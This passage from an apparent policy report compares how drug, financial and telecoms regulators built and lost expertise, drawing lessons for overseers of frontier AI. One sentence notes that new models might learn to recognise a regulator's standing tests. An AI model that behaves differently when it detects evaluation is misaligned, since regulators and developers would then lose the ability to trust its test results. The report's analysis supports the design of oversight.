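Most of these studies measure whom officials favor and how hard they enforce the rules. Even the evidence for the schooling theory is indirect. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms had enforced the rules aggressively, which suggests that they had become skilled at their work. But deHaan and colleagues did not measure when the lawyers gained those skills, and the most able lawyers may have attracted the best offers.

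The résumés of bank regulators show how fast an agency loses people, which limits how much knowledge it can build up. The patent studies come closest to measuring how fast people learn. New examiners train for several months before they join a specialized unit, and the effect of promotions suggests that even after years of practice, examiners can't work twice as fast without becoming less thorough. But neither fact shows when a new examiner's decisions become as good as a veteran's.

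Researchers could probably estimate how much learning time the SEC saves by hiring accountants from industry, using data that Kubic and colleagues already have. They would leave out every review connected to an accountant's old firm, to remove the known bias, and then compare how often recruits from industry and other recruits catch errors in each year of service. If the recruits from industry started well ahead, the size and duration of their lead would show the time saved.

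## How drug regulators built expertise

The history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can show roughly how long a whole agency takes to become competent, which studies of individual accountants or patent examiners can't. Companies have needed FDA approval to sell a new drug since 1938, and since 1992 they have paid for many of the staff who make that decision. Government auditors have tracked the results of that spending.

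### Buying reviewers with industry fees

By the early 1990s, the FDA had too few drug reviewers and could not afford computers for all of them. American patients were waiting for drugs already on sale in Europe, according to the agency's 2005 white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. Congress passed that act in 1992. Drug companies now pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency commits to review deadlines. To keep the fees from replacing tax money, Congress barred the FDA from collecting them if it spends less than a set amount of its regular budget on drug review.

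GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the results ten years later. Its *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) reports that review staff rose from about 1,300 to 2,300 full-time equivalents between 1993 and 2001. Over the same period, the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance over existing treatments.

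Hiring took time. The FDA's drug center, which does most of this work, had 1,407 employees in fiscal year 1992, 1,399 a year later and 1,676 in 1997. The first deadlines tightened gradually to allow for this, and the agency did not have to finish 90% of standard reviews within 12 months until 1997. Although it had been reviewing drugs for half a century, it still had five years to reach that goal, which it met.

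The FDA's total staff stayed at about 9,000 through the 1990s, so as drug review grew, the rest of the agency lost more than 1,000 posts. Inspections of medical device factories declined.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry or taxpayers. The FDA's drug center added 393 people between 1993 and 2001. At that rate, reviews would be 13 months shorter, which matches the fall that GAO reported. The match is partly coincidence, since GAO's figure also includes the time companies spent answering the FDA's questions.

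Other economists give more credit to the law itself. Mary Olson found in 2004 that user fees cut the average review time by 34% beyond what extra resources could explain, according to Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, estimated that without the fee laws, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months to 20.4 between 1991 and 2002. They fell to 14.2, and most of the laws' effect came in the first five years. If Olson is right, deadlines caused some of the speedup that Carpenter and colleagues attribute to staff. Setting deadlines costs less than hiring reviewers, but an agency can meet a deadline without making a decision.

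### Fast decisions and good decisions

The fee law's deadlines require the FDA to answer a company, but the answer doesn't have to be a final decision on the drug. If a problem comes up late in a review, the agency can meet the deadline by sending a letter that says it will approve the drug once the company has dealt with certain issues. Another round of review follows. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median approval time rose from about 13 months to 20, although the FDA was still meeting nearly all its review goals.

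Deadlines may also make decisions worse. Forrest and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Carpenter and others, which found that approvals piled up just before deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings later or to leave the market. Patent examiners also approve more when they have less time. But difficult drugs might take longer to review and carry more risk, so deadlines may not be the whole cause.

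Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of how anything other than clinical evidence affects FDA approvals, and 10 of them mainly measured speed. That focus is understandable, because speed is easier to measure than the quality of a decision. A bad approval may take years to discover, and a bad rejection may never be discovered, because nobody sees how the drug would have performed.

One possible test of judgment is the share of approved drugs that the agency or the manufacturer later withdraws for safety reasons. GAO first compared the eight years before the fee law with the eight years after, and found that withdrawals rose from 3.10% of new drugs to 3.47%. It then compared four-year periods, and found a rise from 1.56% of the drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA replied that the first comparison showed no real increase and that the second depended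 on a few withdrawals. GAO accepted that the numbers were small but stood by both comparisons.

GAO's percentages and totals imply the following counts.

| Years of approval | New drugs approved | Withdrawn for safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.3% |

The FDA had the stronger argument. One more withdrawal among the older drugs would have made the withdrawal rate before the fee law higher than the rate after it. The rate for 1985–1988, when no company paid fees, was nearly as high as the rate for 1997–2000. The FDA approved five of the last seven drugs in a single year, 1997. Approval times for the seven ranged from 6 months to nearly 28 months, so the FDA had not rushed all of them.

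None of this shows that faster review was harmless. The newest drugs had been on sale for only a few years when GAO counted withdrawals, so more may have followed. Whether a drug is withdrawn also depends on the alternatives. Rezulin, a diabetes drug, stayed on the market despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. If 452 approvals over 16 years can't show whether the FDA's judgment got worse, a regulator that handles a dozen frontier models a year won't be able to tell from its failure rate whether its own judgment is getting worse.

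### Learning under deadlines

More worryingly, GAO found that five of the six main review occupations at the FDA lost roughly 9% to 14% of their people each year between 1998 and 2000. The sixth, chemists, lost about 6%. Statisticians had the highest turnover, with 14.1% leaving each year, compared with 3.7% at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Drug companies wanted people who knew how the FDA reviews drugs, and paid them more. The FDA responded by raising the pay of about 250 reviewers, in most cases by up to 10%.

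Officials told GAO that reviewers who stayed were giving up training to meet deadlines. The FDA encouraged reviewers to spend a tenth of their working time, about 20 days a year, on training, mentoring and professional development. Reviewers in the drug center still averaged 19 days, but those in the center for biologics (medicines made from living sources, such as vaccines) averaged only 12. The biologics reviewers probably needed the training most, because they were dealing with gene therapy and other new techniques.

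Meetings with companies took up much of the staff's time. When Congress renewed the fee law in 1997, the FDA also agreed to meet companies promptly during drug development. A typical meeting involved 17 reviewers, and a comprehensive one could take 125 to 545 hours of staff time. Reviewers presumably learned something about new drugs from these meetings, but the FDA was scheduling well over 1,000 of them a year.

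In a survey of drug and biotechnology firms that GAO cites, the share saying that reviewers' lack of expertise was holding up approvals rose from 17% in 1995 to 19% in 1997 and 27% in 2000. Companies are not neutral, and some may question a reviewer's expertise because they dislike the reviewer's questions. But they were complaining even though approvals had become faster, so the complaint deserves some weight. An agency that hires 1,000 people can easily become faster and less expert at the same time, at least for a while.

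The same thing could have happened again after a later hiring wave. That wave left 38% of the drug center's employees with less than two years' experience there, according to Pink Sheet's *CDER's Generational Shift*.

### How long recruits take to become useful

The first delay is hiring, which at the FDA was slow enough to discourage good candidates, according to a report by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service described in Pink Sheet's *FDA Workforce Problems Include Long Hiring Cycle Large Temporary Staff*. In 2016, Congress gave the agency powers to hire faster and pay more. GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022) found that the FDA had used them but had no agency-wide workforce plan. The last plan had covered 2010 to 2012, and the officials in charge a decade later did not know it existed.

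Training takes much longer. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives training times for drug factory inspectors, and a February 2026 GAO report gives them for clinical research and food inspectors.

| Work | Time a new inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Inspecting American drug factories alone | 18 months (the FDA's target) |
| Inspecting foreign drug factories alone | 2–3 years |
| Inspecting clinical research, fully trained | 2–3 years |
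| Inspecting food producers, fully trained | About 2 years |

There seems to be no equivalent official figure for the reviewers who judge applications. But when the FDA began paying extra to keep reviewers in four occupations, it limited the offer to people with at least two years of drug review experience. This suggests that reviewers take a similar time to learn the job.

Many FDA drug inspectors leave before they become fully useful. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the agency's main group of drug inspectors lost 22% of its members a year. If all of them were equally likely to leave, only about 54% of recruits would stay for the two and a half years a typical inspector needs before working alone abroad. The FDA would have to hire almost two people for each one who reached that point. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 inspectors into this group, which has about 230 posts, and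 lost the same number.

The FDA as a whole lost less knowledge than these figures suggest, because 61% of the inspectors who left took other jobs in the agency. But the inspection teams still lost those inspectors' expertise, and the experienced inspectors who remained did fewer inspections because they were busy training newcomers. Officials said inspectors left mainly because of frequent travel. An AI regulator could avoid frequent travel more easily than it could avoid competing with industry for staff.

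GAO reported in 2023 that the FDA was having trouble training staff in regenerative medicine, which includes cell and gene therapies. This is the closest the FDA comes to the situation of an AI overseer, because its long experience with ordinary drugs helps only partly with treatments that work in new ways.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In fiscal year 2024, the FDA had the equivalent of 19,744 full-time staff, about twice as many as in 2008, and industry fees supplied nearly half of its money. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced about 3,500 layoffs at the agency, and many other employees retired or resigned. The drug center had a net loss of 1,093 people in fiscal year 2025, and the biologics center lost 224 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). By April 2026 the whole agency had shrunk by 4,550 people, or almost 22%, according to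 government figures cited by Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman who asked GAO to investigate.

The FDA's then-commissioner told senators that the cuts had mainly affected administrative staff and had not changed any approval schedules, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But the agency later said it had lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). Both statements could be true if most of the reviewers left by choice.

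The commissioner was right about the schedules. Endpoints News analyzed the 53 novel drugs and biologics that the FDA approved in 2025, according to the FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Only two took longer than 12 months after the agency accepted the application, and it had formally extended both reviews. The pace was still holding in July 2026, according to Beasley in *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics*. The Endpoints analysis covers only approved drugs, so it can't show whether the FDA wrongly turned others down.

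Janet Woodcock and Richard Pazdur, two former senior FDA officials, said in 2026 that the agency now lacked expertise, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency*. On-time reviews don't prove them wrong, because in 2000 and 2001 the FDA met nearly all its deadlines while reviewers missed some of their recommended training. The same could be happening again, and the damage would show up later, when reviewers face a kind of drug they never learned about.

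Rebuilding has been slow. By May 2026 the FDA had hired only 350 of the 3,200 reviewers and inspectors it wanted, according to Pallone. In November it still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). An inspector who starts now probably won't inspect a foreign factory alone until at least late 2028.

Fee funding did not protect the agency from any of this. The FDA told industry representatives that it had spent some of the fees on severance pay for people who had worked on drug reviews. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA staff cuts could disrupt drug reviews*, deep cuts to tax-funded work could also end the FDA's right to collect fees at all, because of the rule that stops Congress from replacing tax money with fees. Planning also suffered. In January 2024 the FDA had finally produced a workforce plan, which listed AI among the skills it needed, but about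 a year later officials told GAO that the plan was no longer current.

An AI overseer might recover faster from such a loss. In the earlier model of an overseer's knowledge, suppose a tenth of the staff normally leave each year and a sudden cut removes a fifth of what the overseer knows. The overseer regains half of that loss in about three years if knowledge has a five-year half-life, but in under a year if the half-life is one year. This assumes that people keep learning and joining at the old rate, which the FDA has struggled to achieve.

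### What would work for AI

American drug companies must apply for approval before they sell a new drug, and they may not leave relevant data out of the application. This greatly narrows the gap between what companies know and what regulators know. The applications also give reviewers a steady supply of cases to learn from, with 137 new applications for drugs and biologics in fiscal year 2004. AI overseers mostly lack such a system. The EU's AI Office can demand information and order changes, but developers don't need its approval to launch a model. A legislature could require developers to apply for approval of frontier models without waiting for better science.

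Fees on AI developers could pay for the reviewers. The FDA expected to spend $332 million on reviewing drugs and biologics in 2002, or about $144,000 for each member of the review staff. At that rate, the 160 people Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models in the EU would cost $23 million a year. AI specialists today would cost several times more, but the leading developers could still easily afford the fees.

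An AI regulator's independence would be harder to protect. FDA reviewers generally don't know how much a particular company has paid, but an AI regulator with five paying companies could hardly keep that secret. Carpenter and colleagues found no evidence that large or politically active drug companies benefited more than others from the fee law, but they studied an industry with many more companies.

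Drug applications follow a standard pattern. They contain animal studies, usually three phases of human trials, and details of how the company makes the drug. Specialists in each field review their own part. A company can ask the FDA to assess the design of its main trial before the trial begins. The agency aims to answer within 45 days. If it agrees to the design, it will not change its mind unless it learns of a new public health concern.

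Agreeing on tests in advance looks like the most useful FDA practice for AI overseers to copy. A developer and a regulator would agree before a test which result counts as a failure, which OpenAI's safety report on o3 left out. But the regulator could not safely promise to accept the same test for years, because new models might learn to recognize it. Advance agreements also take a lot of work, since each one at the FDA took at least as much effort as a formal meeting. Companies requested 71 of them in 1999 and 346 in 2004.

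The biggest difference from AI is that a drug stays the same after approval, so what reviewers learn about it remains true, and reports from doctors add to it. Most harmful side effects come to light within two or three years of a drug's launch. In that time, developers usually replace an AI model several times. Even a review at the FDA's pace would be too slow for AI. If AI time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about fivefold during the ten months the FDA allows for reviewing a standard drug.

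In fiscal year 2004, drug companies submitted 2,481 manufacturing changes to the FDA, or about 18 for every new application. They had to wait for approval only for the more significant changes. An AI regulator could likewise require approval before a developer weakens a safeguard or adds a dangerous capability, and accept a simple notice for other changes.

Sorting AI updates this way would take more expertise than sorting drug changes. A drug company that moves production to a new machine knows what it changed and can test whether the tablets are still the same. A developer that trains a model further may not know what else the model has learned to do until someone tests it, so the regulator would need skilled testers just to decide which updates to review.

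## How financial regulators built expertise after failures

Banks and brokers need a license to operate, but they can usually launch a product or change how they fund themselves without asking their supervisor first. The supervisor then has to notice the change and work out whether it is dangerous. The EU's AI Office is in a similar position with AI developers. When financial supervisors miss something serious, a firm may collapse, and the official inquiry that follows can show what the supervisors had failed to understand.

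### The Madoff examinations

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known New York trading firm and an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme. He reported trades he had never made and paid clients with other clients' money. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had not caught him. Kotz told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since June 1992 and had conducted two investigations and three examinations.

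The complaints were specific. One from 2005 listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely." Emails that examiners found at another firm in 2004 explained step by step that Madoff couldn't be trading as many options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) as he claimed, because the exchanges did not handle enough of them.

In 16 years, nobody at the SEC confirmed with an independent party that Madoff's trades existed, although staff came close several times. In 1992 they asked for the central share depository's records, but got them from Madoff himself. In a later examination, the team drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulatory body for trading data, then decided the data would take too long to review. Another team's manager wrote to the institution that supposedly handled the trades. It replied that Madoff's account showed no activity in the period,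 and the manager didn't follow up.

Outside experts hired by the SEC's inspector general concluded that the agency's examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm supposedly executed, cleared and settled its trades (*Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities*, 2009). A real trade leaves records with several organizations that the trader doesn't control. An examiner who doesn't know this may not see why a letter to one of those organizations could settle whether the trades happened.

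Yet the SEC already employed people who knew what to check. Its Washington team looked for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders, because that was the team's specialty. Nobody consulted the agency's specialists in investment advisers, who managers later acknowledged would have known to verify the returns and find out who held the assets.

Madoff's fraud was not technically new. It was a Ponzi scheme, and some industry leaders described the strategy he claimed to use as common and unsophisticated. Kotz found that many private firms, which had no power to demand documents, had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. He found no evidence that improper connections to Madoff had influenced the examinations, so regulatory capture is not a good explanation for their failure either.

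The examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had already looked at his business. An AI developer could use a superficial government test in the same way.

The SEC accepted all 37 of the experts' recommendations. One was that half of its examination staff should earn an industry certification within three years, and by July 2009 the agency reported training more than 300 of them as fraud examiners. Another was to require examiners to check a sample of transactions with an independent party. That rule could have helped even inexperienced examiners expose Madoff, and an agency can write one much faster than it can train 300 people.

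### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, grew for a decade on short-term loans from other banks and relied much less than its rivals on customers' deposits, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Other banks stopped lending in August 2007. The Bank of England had to step in, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank in more than a century.

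The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, had its internal auditors review what its supervisors had done since January 2005. According to the account of the review in *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), the department supervising Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurance companies until June 2006. The bank then went to a team whose only other major company was an insurance group, and was not supervised alongside other deposit-taking banks until February 2007.

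Supervisors at the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) held no formal progress meetings with Northern Rock in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007 before the crisis. Five of the seven were on the same day and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007. None of the three heads of department responsible for Northern Rock met its senior management, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

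In February 2006, an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, as The CFO also reported. The panel's information pack met the FSA's requirements, but these did not include any developed financial analysis, so the panel could not easily see how unusual the bank's funding was. A table comparing a few banks' sources of funding would have helped more than advanced mathematics. AI overseers can make the same mistake if they read developers' safety reports without comparing them.

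The Financial Services Authority (FSA) said its supervision of Northern Rock had failed mainly because it had too little contact with the bank, too few staff and too little attention from management. It also argued that better supervision might not have saved the bank. That may be true, but an agency reviewing itself has reason to prefer an explanation that leaves its basic approach intact, and the FSA's board reaffirmed that approach the same day. A parliamentary committee had also criticized the FSA for devoting too little time and too few resources to supervising the bank, according to Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock*.

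The FSA set a minimum number of supervisors for each high-impact firm, created a group of specialists to check their work, and promised better training. It expected to add 100 staff within a year, bringing the total to more than 600 (Walsh, 2008). The main measures it announced did not include higher pay. Its chief executive said the program would be complete by the end of 2008, according to MPA's *FSA failed Northern Rock*. But in October 2008, the government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland, a far larger bank than Northern Rock. Parliament replaced the FSA with two new regulators in 2013.

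### Complex credit products

Supervision of complex credit products went wrong in a similar way. From the late 1990s, banks increasingly bundled loans into securities, bundled pieces of those securities into new ones, and bought credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against borrowers failing to pay. The American insurer AIG sold huge amounts of these swaps. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw savings banks, also supervised AIG as a group. After the US government rescued AIG in September 2008, the agency's acting director told Congress that the agency had not foreseen how much risk the swaps had concentrated in the company.

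Better knowledge might not have been enough. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, concluded in 2011 that regulators had plenty of power in many areas and chose not to use it.

In all three cases, the supervisors' experience was in a different area from the one they had to oversee. Front-running specialists examined a Ponzi scheme, insurance supervisors oversaw a bank, and savings-bank supervisors oversaw a seller of credit derivatives. An AI regulator with capable staff could have the same problem if, for example, it asked experts on discriminatory hiring software to judge whether a model could help someone hack a power grid.

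### The SEC's risk division

The SEC responded to the financial crisis by creating a Division of Risk, Strategy, and Financial Innovation in September 2009, partly by combining its existing offices for economic analysis and risk assessment. Henry Hu, a professor, became its first director. Within two months, the SEC (2009) announced three senior recruits. Richard Bookstaber had managed risk at Salomon Brothers and Morgan Stanley, Adam Glass had founded a law firm's structured finance and derivatives practice, and Bruce Kraus had spent more than 20 years in corporate and securities law. The SEC was able to quickly hire people who understood complex credit products, but it did so a year after the crash.

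The division also recruited less senior specialists. In a 2010 job notice, the SEC offered two-year appointments, extendable to four years, that required advanced quantitative or financial skills but no work experience. By the earlier calculation for secondments, two years is a sensible length, but four is too long if knowledge goes out of date quickly.

The SEC's *Division of Risk, Strategy, and Financial Innovation* shows that the division had seven specialized offices by June 2012. The division later became the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis. The staff figures below come from the SEC's *FY 2017 Budget Request by Program* and *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025).

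| Fiscal year | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 133 |
| 2017 (requested) | 163 |
| 2024 | 194 |
| 2025 (budgeted) | 183 |
| 2026 (requested) | 169 |

The division grew by 46% in the nine years to 2024. It then lost 12% of its staff in fiscal year 2025, compared with 18% for the whole SEC, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). By December 2025 it had 170 employees, according to an SEC list (2026). Of the 61 SEC employees GAO interviewed, 33 said departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them, though the sample was not representative. The SEC had also frozen most hiring since the start of fiscal year 2024, which probably does more damage than departures when a subject changes quickly.

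It is harder to tell whether the division improved the SEC's decisions. In fiscal year 2015 it reviewed 71 of the SEC's own rules and 52 from self-regulatory bodies such as stock exchanges, and advised on more than 3,500 other matters. Colleagues used the division, but they might have made the same decisions without it. Most of its staff supported rulemaking. Some of that work presumably helped the SEC understand markets, and some was the mandatory analysis that slows American rulemaking.

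In one fraud case, the SEC accused an investment adviser of "cherry-picking," or waiting to see which options trades made money before deciding whose account they belonged to. The division's staff calculated whether luck could explain the results. As a simplified example, if half of all trades make money on the first day, the chance that 20 honestly assigned trades all do so is about one in a million. Similar reasoning could have helped the staff who received complaints about Madoff's improbably steady returns. But the cherry-picking case comes from a budget request, where agencies naturally describe their successes, and nobody seems to have tested the division's value by comparing cases it worked on with similar ones it did not.

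The division now assigns far more people to proving suspected violations than to spotting new risks. The SEC's *About the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis*, updated in November 2026, lists more than 30 people in the litigation office, 11 in the risk assessment office, and ten in an office that builds AI tools for SEC staff. Those ten could help if the SEC has to judge how financial firms use AI, because building such tools is one way to gain absorptive capacity.

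### Training a bank examiner

Hiring Bookstaber took weeks, but training an ordinary bank examiner takes about four years at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and supervises many banks. Training ends when the examiner earns a qualification called a commission. A trainee who started when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be finishing about now.

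Many FDIC trainees leave during the four years before they can earn a commission. About 6% to 7% of FDIC examiners resigned each year from 2021 to 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report finds workplace environment in wake of sexual harassment charges, examiner attrition* (2024). But turnover among examiners with two years of training was 15.4%, compared with 4.3% for other employees with two years of service. If 15.4% of trainees left in each of the four years, about 51% of recruits would earn a commission. If the rate fell to 7% after the second year, about 62% would. At those rates, the FDIC would have to hire 1.6 to 2 people for each examiner it commissioned.

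Examiners learn about loans, accounting and management, which change slowly enough to justify a long training program. If an AI regulator copied the whole program, some of the material would be out of date before trainees qualified. The regulator could instead let trainees do limited work early, such as checking whether a developer had met the conditions of an earlier agreement, while specialists handled the newest tests.

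In the 1980s, a regional Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings institutions lost much of its supervisory staff and needed at least two years to rebuild its expertise, according to research described in Bank Director's *FDIC Staffing Shortages Could Impact Banks*. The institutions took more risks in the meantime. The researchers attributed about 24 additional failures to the gap in expertise, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the insurance fund. The supervisors were restoring knowledge that the industry already had, so building expertise in a new subject should take longer.

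The FDIC may again run short of qualified examiners. Departures and withdrawn job offers have reduced their number while reviews of problem banks and cyber risks have increased, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape*.

### From new product to working expertise

The three failures give a rough estimate of how far regulators' expertise lagged behind events. For Madoff, the lag starts at the first complaint, because his method was not new.

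| Case | Start | Failure | Expertise due or in place | Lag from start | Lag from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | 1992 | December 2008 | September 2012: deadline for certifying half of examiners | 20 years | 4 years |
| Northern Rock's funding | About 1998 | September 2007 | End of 2008: planned end of the FSA's reforms | 10 years | 1 year |
| Complex credit products | Late 1990s | September 2008 | June 2012: SEC risk division has seven specialized offices | About 14 years | 4 years |

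The regulators probably took longer to build expertise than these dates suggest. Two of the dates are targets, and the third shows only that the SEC had set up the offices by then. A certified examiner or a new office might still miss the next fraud.

Most of the delay came before the failures. The agencies took about a decade or more to see that they needed a response, but once a disaster had made the problem obvious, they planned or built one within one to four years. This pattern fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of lockout and suggests that an AI overseer could save more time by finding gaps in its expertise early than by speeding up its training courses.

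### Learning before a disaster

These cases seem to support the common claim that regulators learn mainly from disasters, but they can't really test it, because official inquiries usually follow failures. If a supervisor understands a new product in time and quietly makes a bank change course, there is often no collapse and so no inquiry.

The FDA's fee-funded expansion in the 1990s is a partial counterexample, because it responded to slow approvals, not to a disaster. An agency can evidently build expertise without a catastrophe if someone powerful wants the work done and funding is steady.

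The SEC also tried to learn about new products in advance through its Strategic Hub for Innovation and Financial Technology, but the hub had the equivalent of only 8 full-time staff in fiscal year 2024, out of 4,920 across the agency. In 2025 the SEC moved the hub's work to other parts of the agency. A unit that follows new technology is easy to cut because its successes are hard to see.

Even when supervisors learn in time, they may not act. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC identified many problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, according to regreport.info's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23 may rest* (2024). They took no enforcement action, and both banks failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $22.5 billion to the deposit insurance fund. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found weaknesses in how the two agencies escalate such concerns.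 AI overseers could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for fixing each serious weakness they find in a developer's safeguards, and deciding in advance what to do if the developer misses it.

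## How telecoms regulators gained and lost expertise

The financial regulators built most of their new expertise after something went badly wrong. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone services and most non-government use of radio frequencies, once built expertise to meet a deadline. In August 1993, Congress gave it a year to start auctioning radio licenses. The agency had never held an auction, but in July 1994 it ran one with a design nobody had tried before. Yet between 1948 and 2010, it lost more than 60% of its engineers.

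### A year to design an auction

The FCC used to award licenses after hearings that could take years. In 1982 Congress let it use lotteries instead, and these attracted nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licenses, according to McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie's *The Greatest Auction in History*. Many winners had no plans to run a phone company. Winners from outside the telephone industry eventually sold about 85% of their licenses, as FCC chairman Reed Hundt testified in the House Budget Committee's *Implementation of FCC Spectrum Auctions* (1994).

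The FCC's first auction plan came from Evan Kwerel, a staff economist who had co-written a 1985 paper recommending auctions. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Evan Kwerel on the Origins of Spectrum Auctions* (2022), he recalls that he didn't know much about auctions but knew more than anyone else at the agency. Under his plan, companies that wanted a frequency band for the whole country would submit sealed bids. The FCC would then auction the regional licenses one after another, and the highest national bidder would win only if its bid exceeded the sum of the highest regional bids.

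Selling licenses one at a time works badly when a license is worth more to a company that also holds a neighboring one. McAfee and colleagues describe two licenses that are worth $1 each to a bidder separately but $3 together. The bidder might pay $2 for the first, expecting to get the second for $1. Once it owns the first, the second is worth $2 to it, so it may pay up to that amount and spend $4 on a pair worth $3. If it bids cautiously to avoid this, the licenses may go to someone who values them less.

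Economists working for phone companies proposed two similar solutions. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson of Stanford advised Pacific Bell, and Preston McAfee advised AirTouch. Both plans called for selling all the licenses at once, in rounds. In each round, companies bid on whichever licenses they want. The FCC then publishes the highest bid for each license and sets a minimum for the next round, perhaps 5% or 10% higher. In Milgrom and Wilson's version, which the FCC preferred, every license stays open until the bidding stops on all of them. A company that finds one license too expensive can therefore switch to a similar one.

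But each company would rather wait and see what the others will pay, and if they all wait, there is no auction. Milgrom and Wilson's "activity rule" solved this by requiring each company to hold the highest bid, or make a new one, on a set share of the licenses it hopes to win. If the share is 50%, a company that wants 12 licenses must do so on at least six. In the first auctions, the share rose from a third to two thirds and then to 100%.

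The FCC formally proposed Kwerel's plan 44 days after the law passed, chose the new design after 210 days and opened the first auction after 349. But Kwerel had been working on the idea since at least 1985, and economists had developed much of the theory in the 1980s. So the FCC spent that year learning to apply existing knowledge, which is easier than creating new knowledge.

### How non-experts could use the design

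Kwerel's plan cited so many economics papers that phone companies hired leading auction theorists to respond. When the FCC looked for its own adviser, the theorists Kwerel called were already working for bidders. McAfee suggested John McMillan, his frequent co-author, and the FCC hired him.

A bidder's consultant recommended the FCC's adviser, which is a little worrying. McAfee and colleagues write that the academics generally refused to defend their clients' aims when these conflicted with the public interest, but they were among those academics. Kwerel recalls economists whose views reflected their clients' interests. The phone company MCI, for example, lobbied for a nationwide license that existing wireless companies could not have bid for.

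The companies' conflicting interests gave the FCC better protection. The companies had to argue in public filings, so their consultants had good reason to expose flaws in one another's proposals. AI developers are also rivals, but they may agree on some questions, such as how strict safety tests should be.

Laboratory tests helped settle the argument. In experiments sponsored by Pacific Bell, Caltech students bid for imaginary licenses that they could then resell to the experimenters at preset prices, so the experimenters knew who ought to win. Stanford University News Service's *FCC to try novel auction for selling personal communication licenses* gives the results.

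| Auction design | National bidder won when it valued the licenses most | National bidder won when regional bidders valued them more |
|---|---|---|
| FCC's first plan | 92% | 53% |
| Simultaneous rounds | 88% | 0% |

These results suited Pacific Bell, which wanted regional licenses. But the FCC also hired experimental economists at Caltech. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) describes how experiments contributed to the rules, software and running of the first auctions. In one exercise, students who had already played companies returned solely to find ways to manipulate the auction (Ferreira, *Economics and the success of the spectrum auctions*). The researchers also used a separate program to check the FCC's calculations.

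Hundt still had to decide whether to take the risk, and one senior official told Kwerel, "I don't want us to be a beta test site." According to Milgrom's *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2004), Hundt asked the FCC's economists whether they would choose this design if they could have any they liked, and asked the people who would run the auction whether it could work in the time available. The answers were useful only because the FCC employed people who understood the proposals. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* likewise describes the agency's own economists as crucial for seeking and interpreting outside advice.

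Bidders found the auction easier than it looked. Milgrom compared it to the New York Stock Exchange, where investors can ignore most of the thousands of listings. His team gave bidders software to keep track of prices, and the FCC left enough time between rounds for companies to reconsider.

FCC staff did not follow all of the theorists' advice. Milgrom argued for large minimum bid increases between rounds. An increase of size s can give a license to a bidder who doesn't value it most only if the top two valuations are within about s of each other. The chance of this is roughly proportional to s, and the loss is at most s, so the expected loss is roughly proportional to s². With 10% increases, that loss is on the order of 1%. Halving the increases would reduce it further but make the auction about twice as long. Most of the economists agreed with Milgrom, but the FCC was wary of large increases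 and varied their size according to the amount of competition in earlier rounds.

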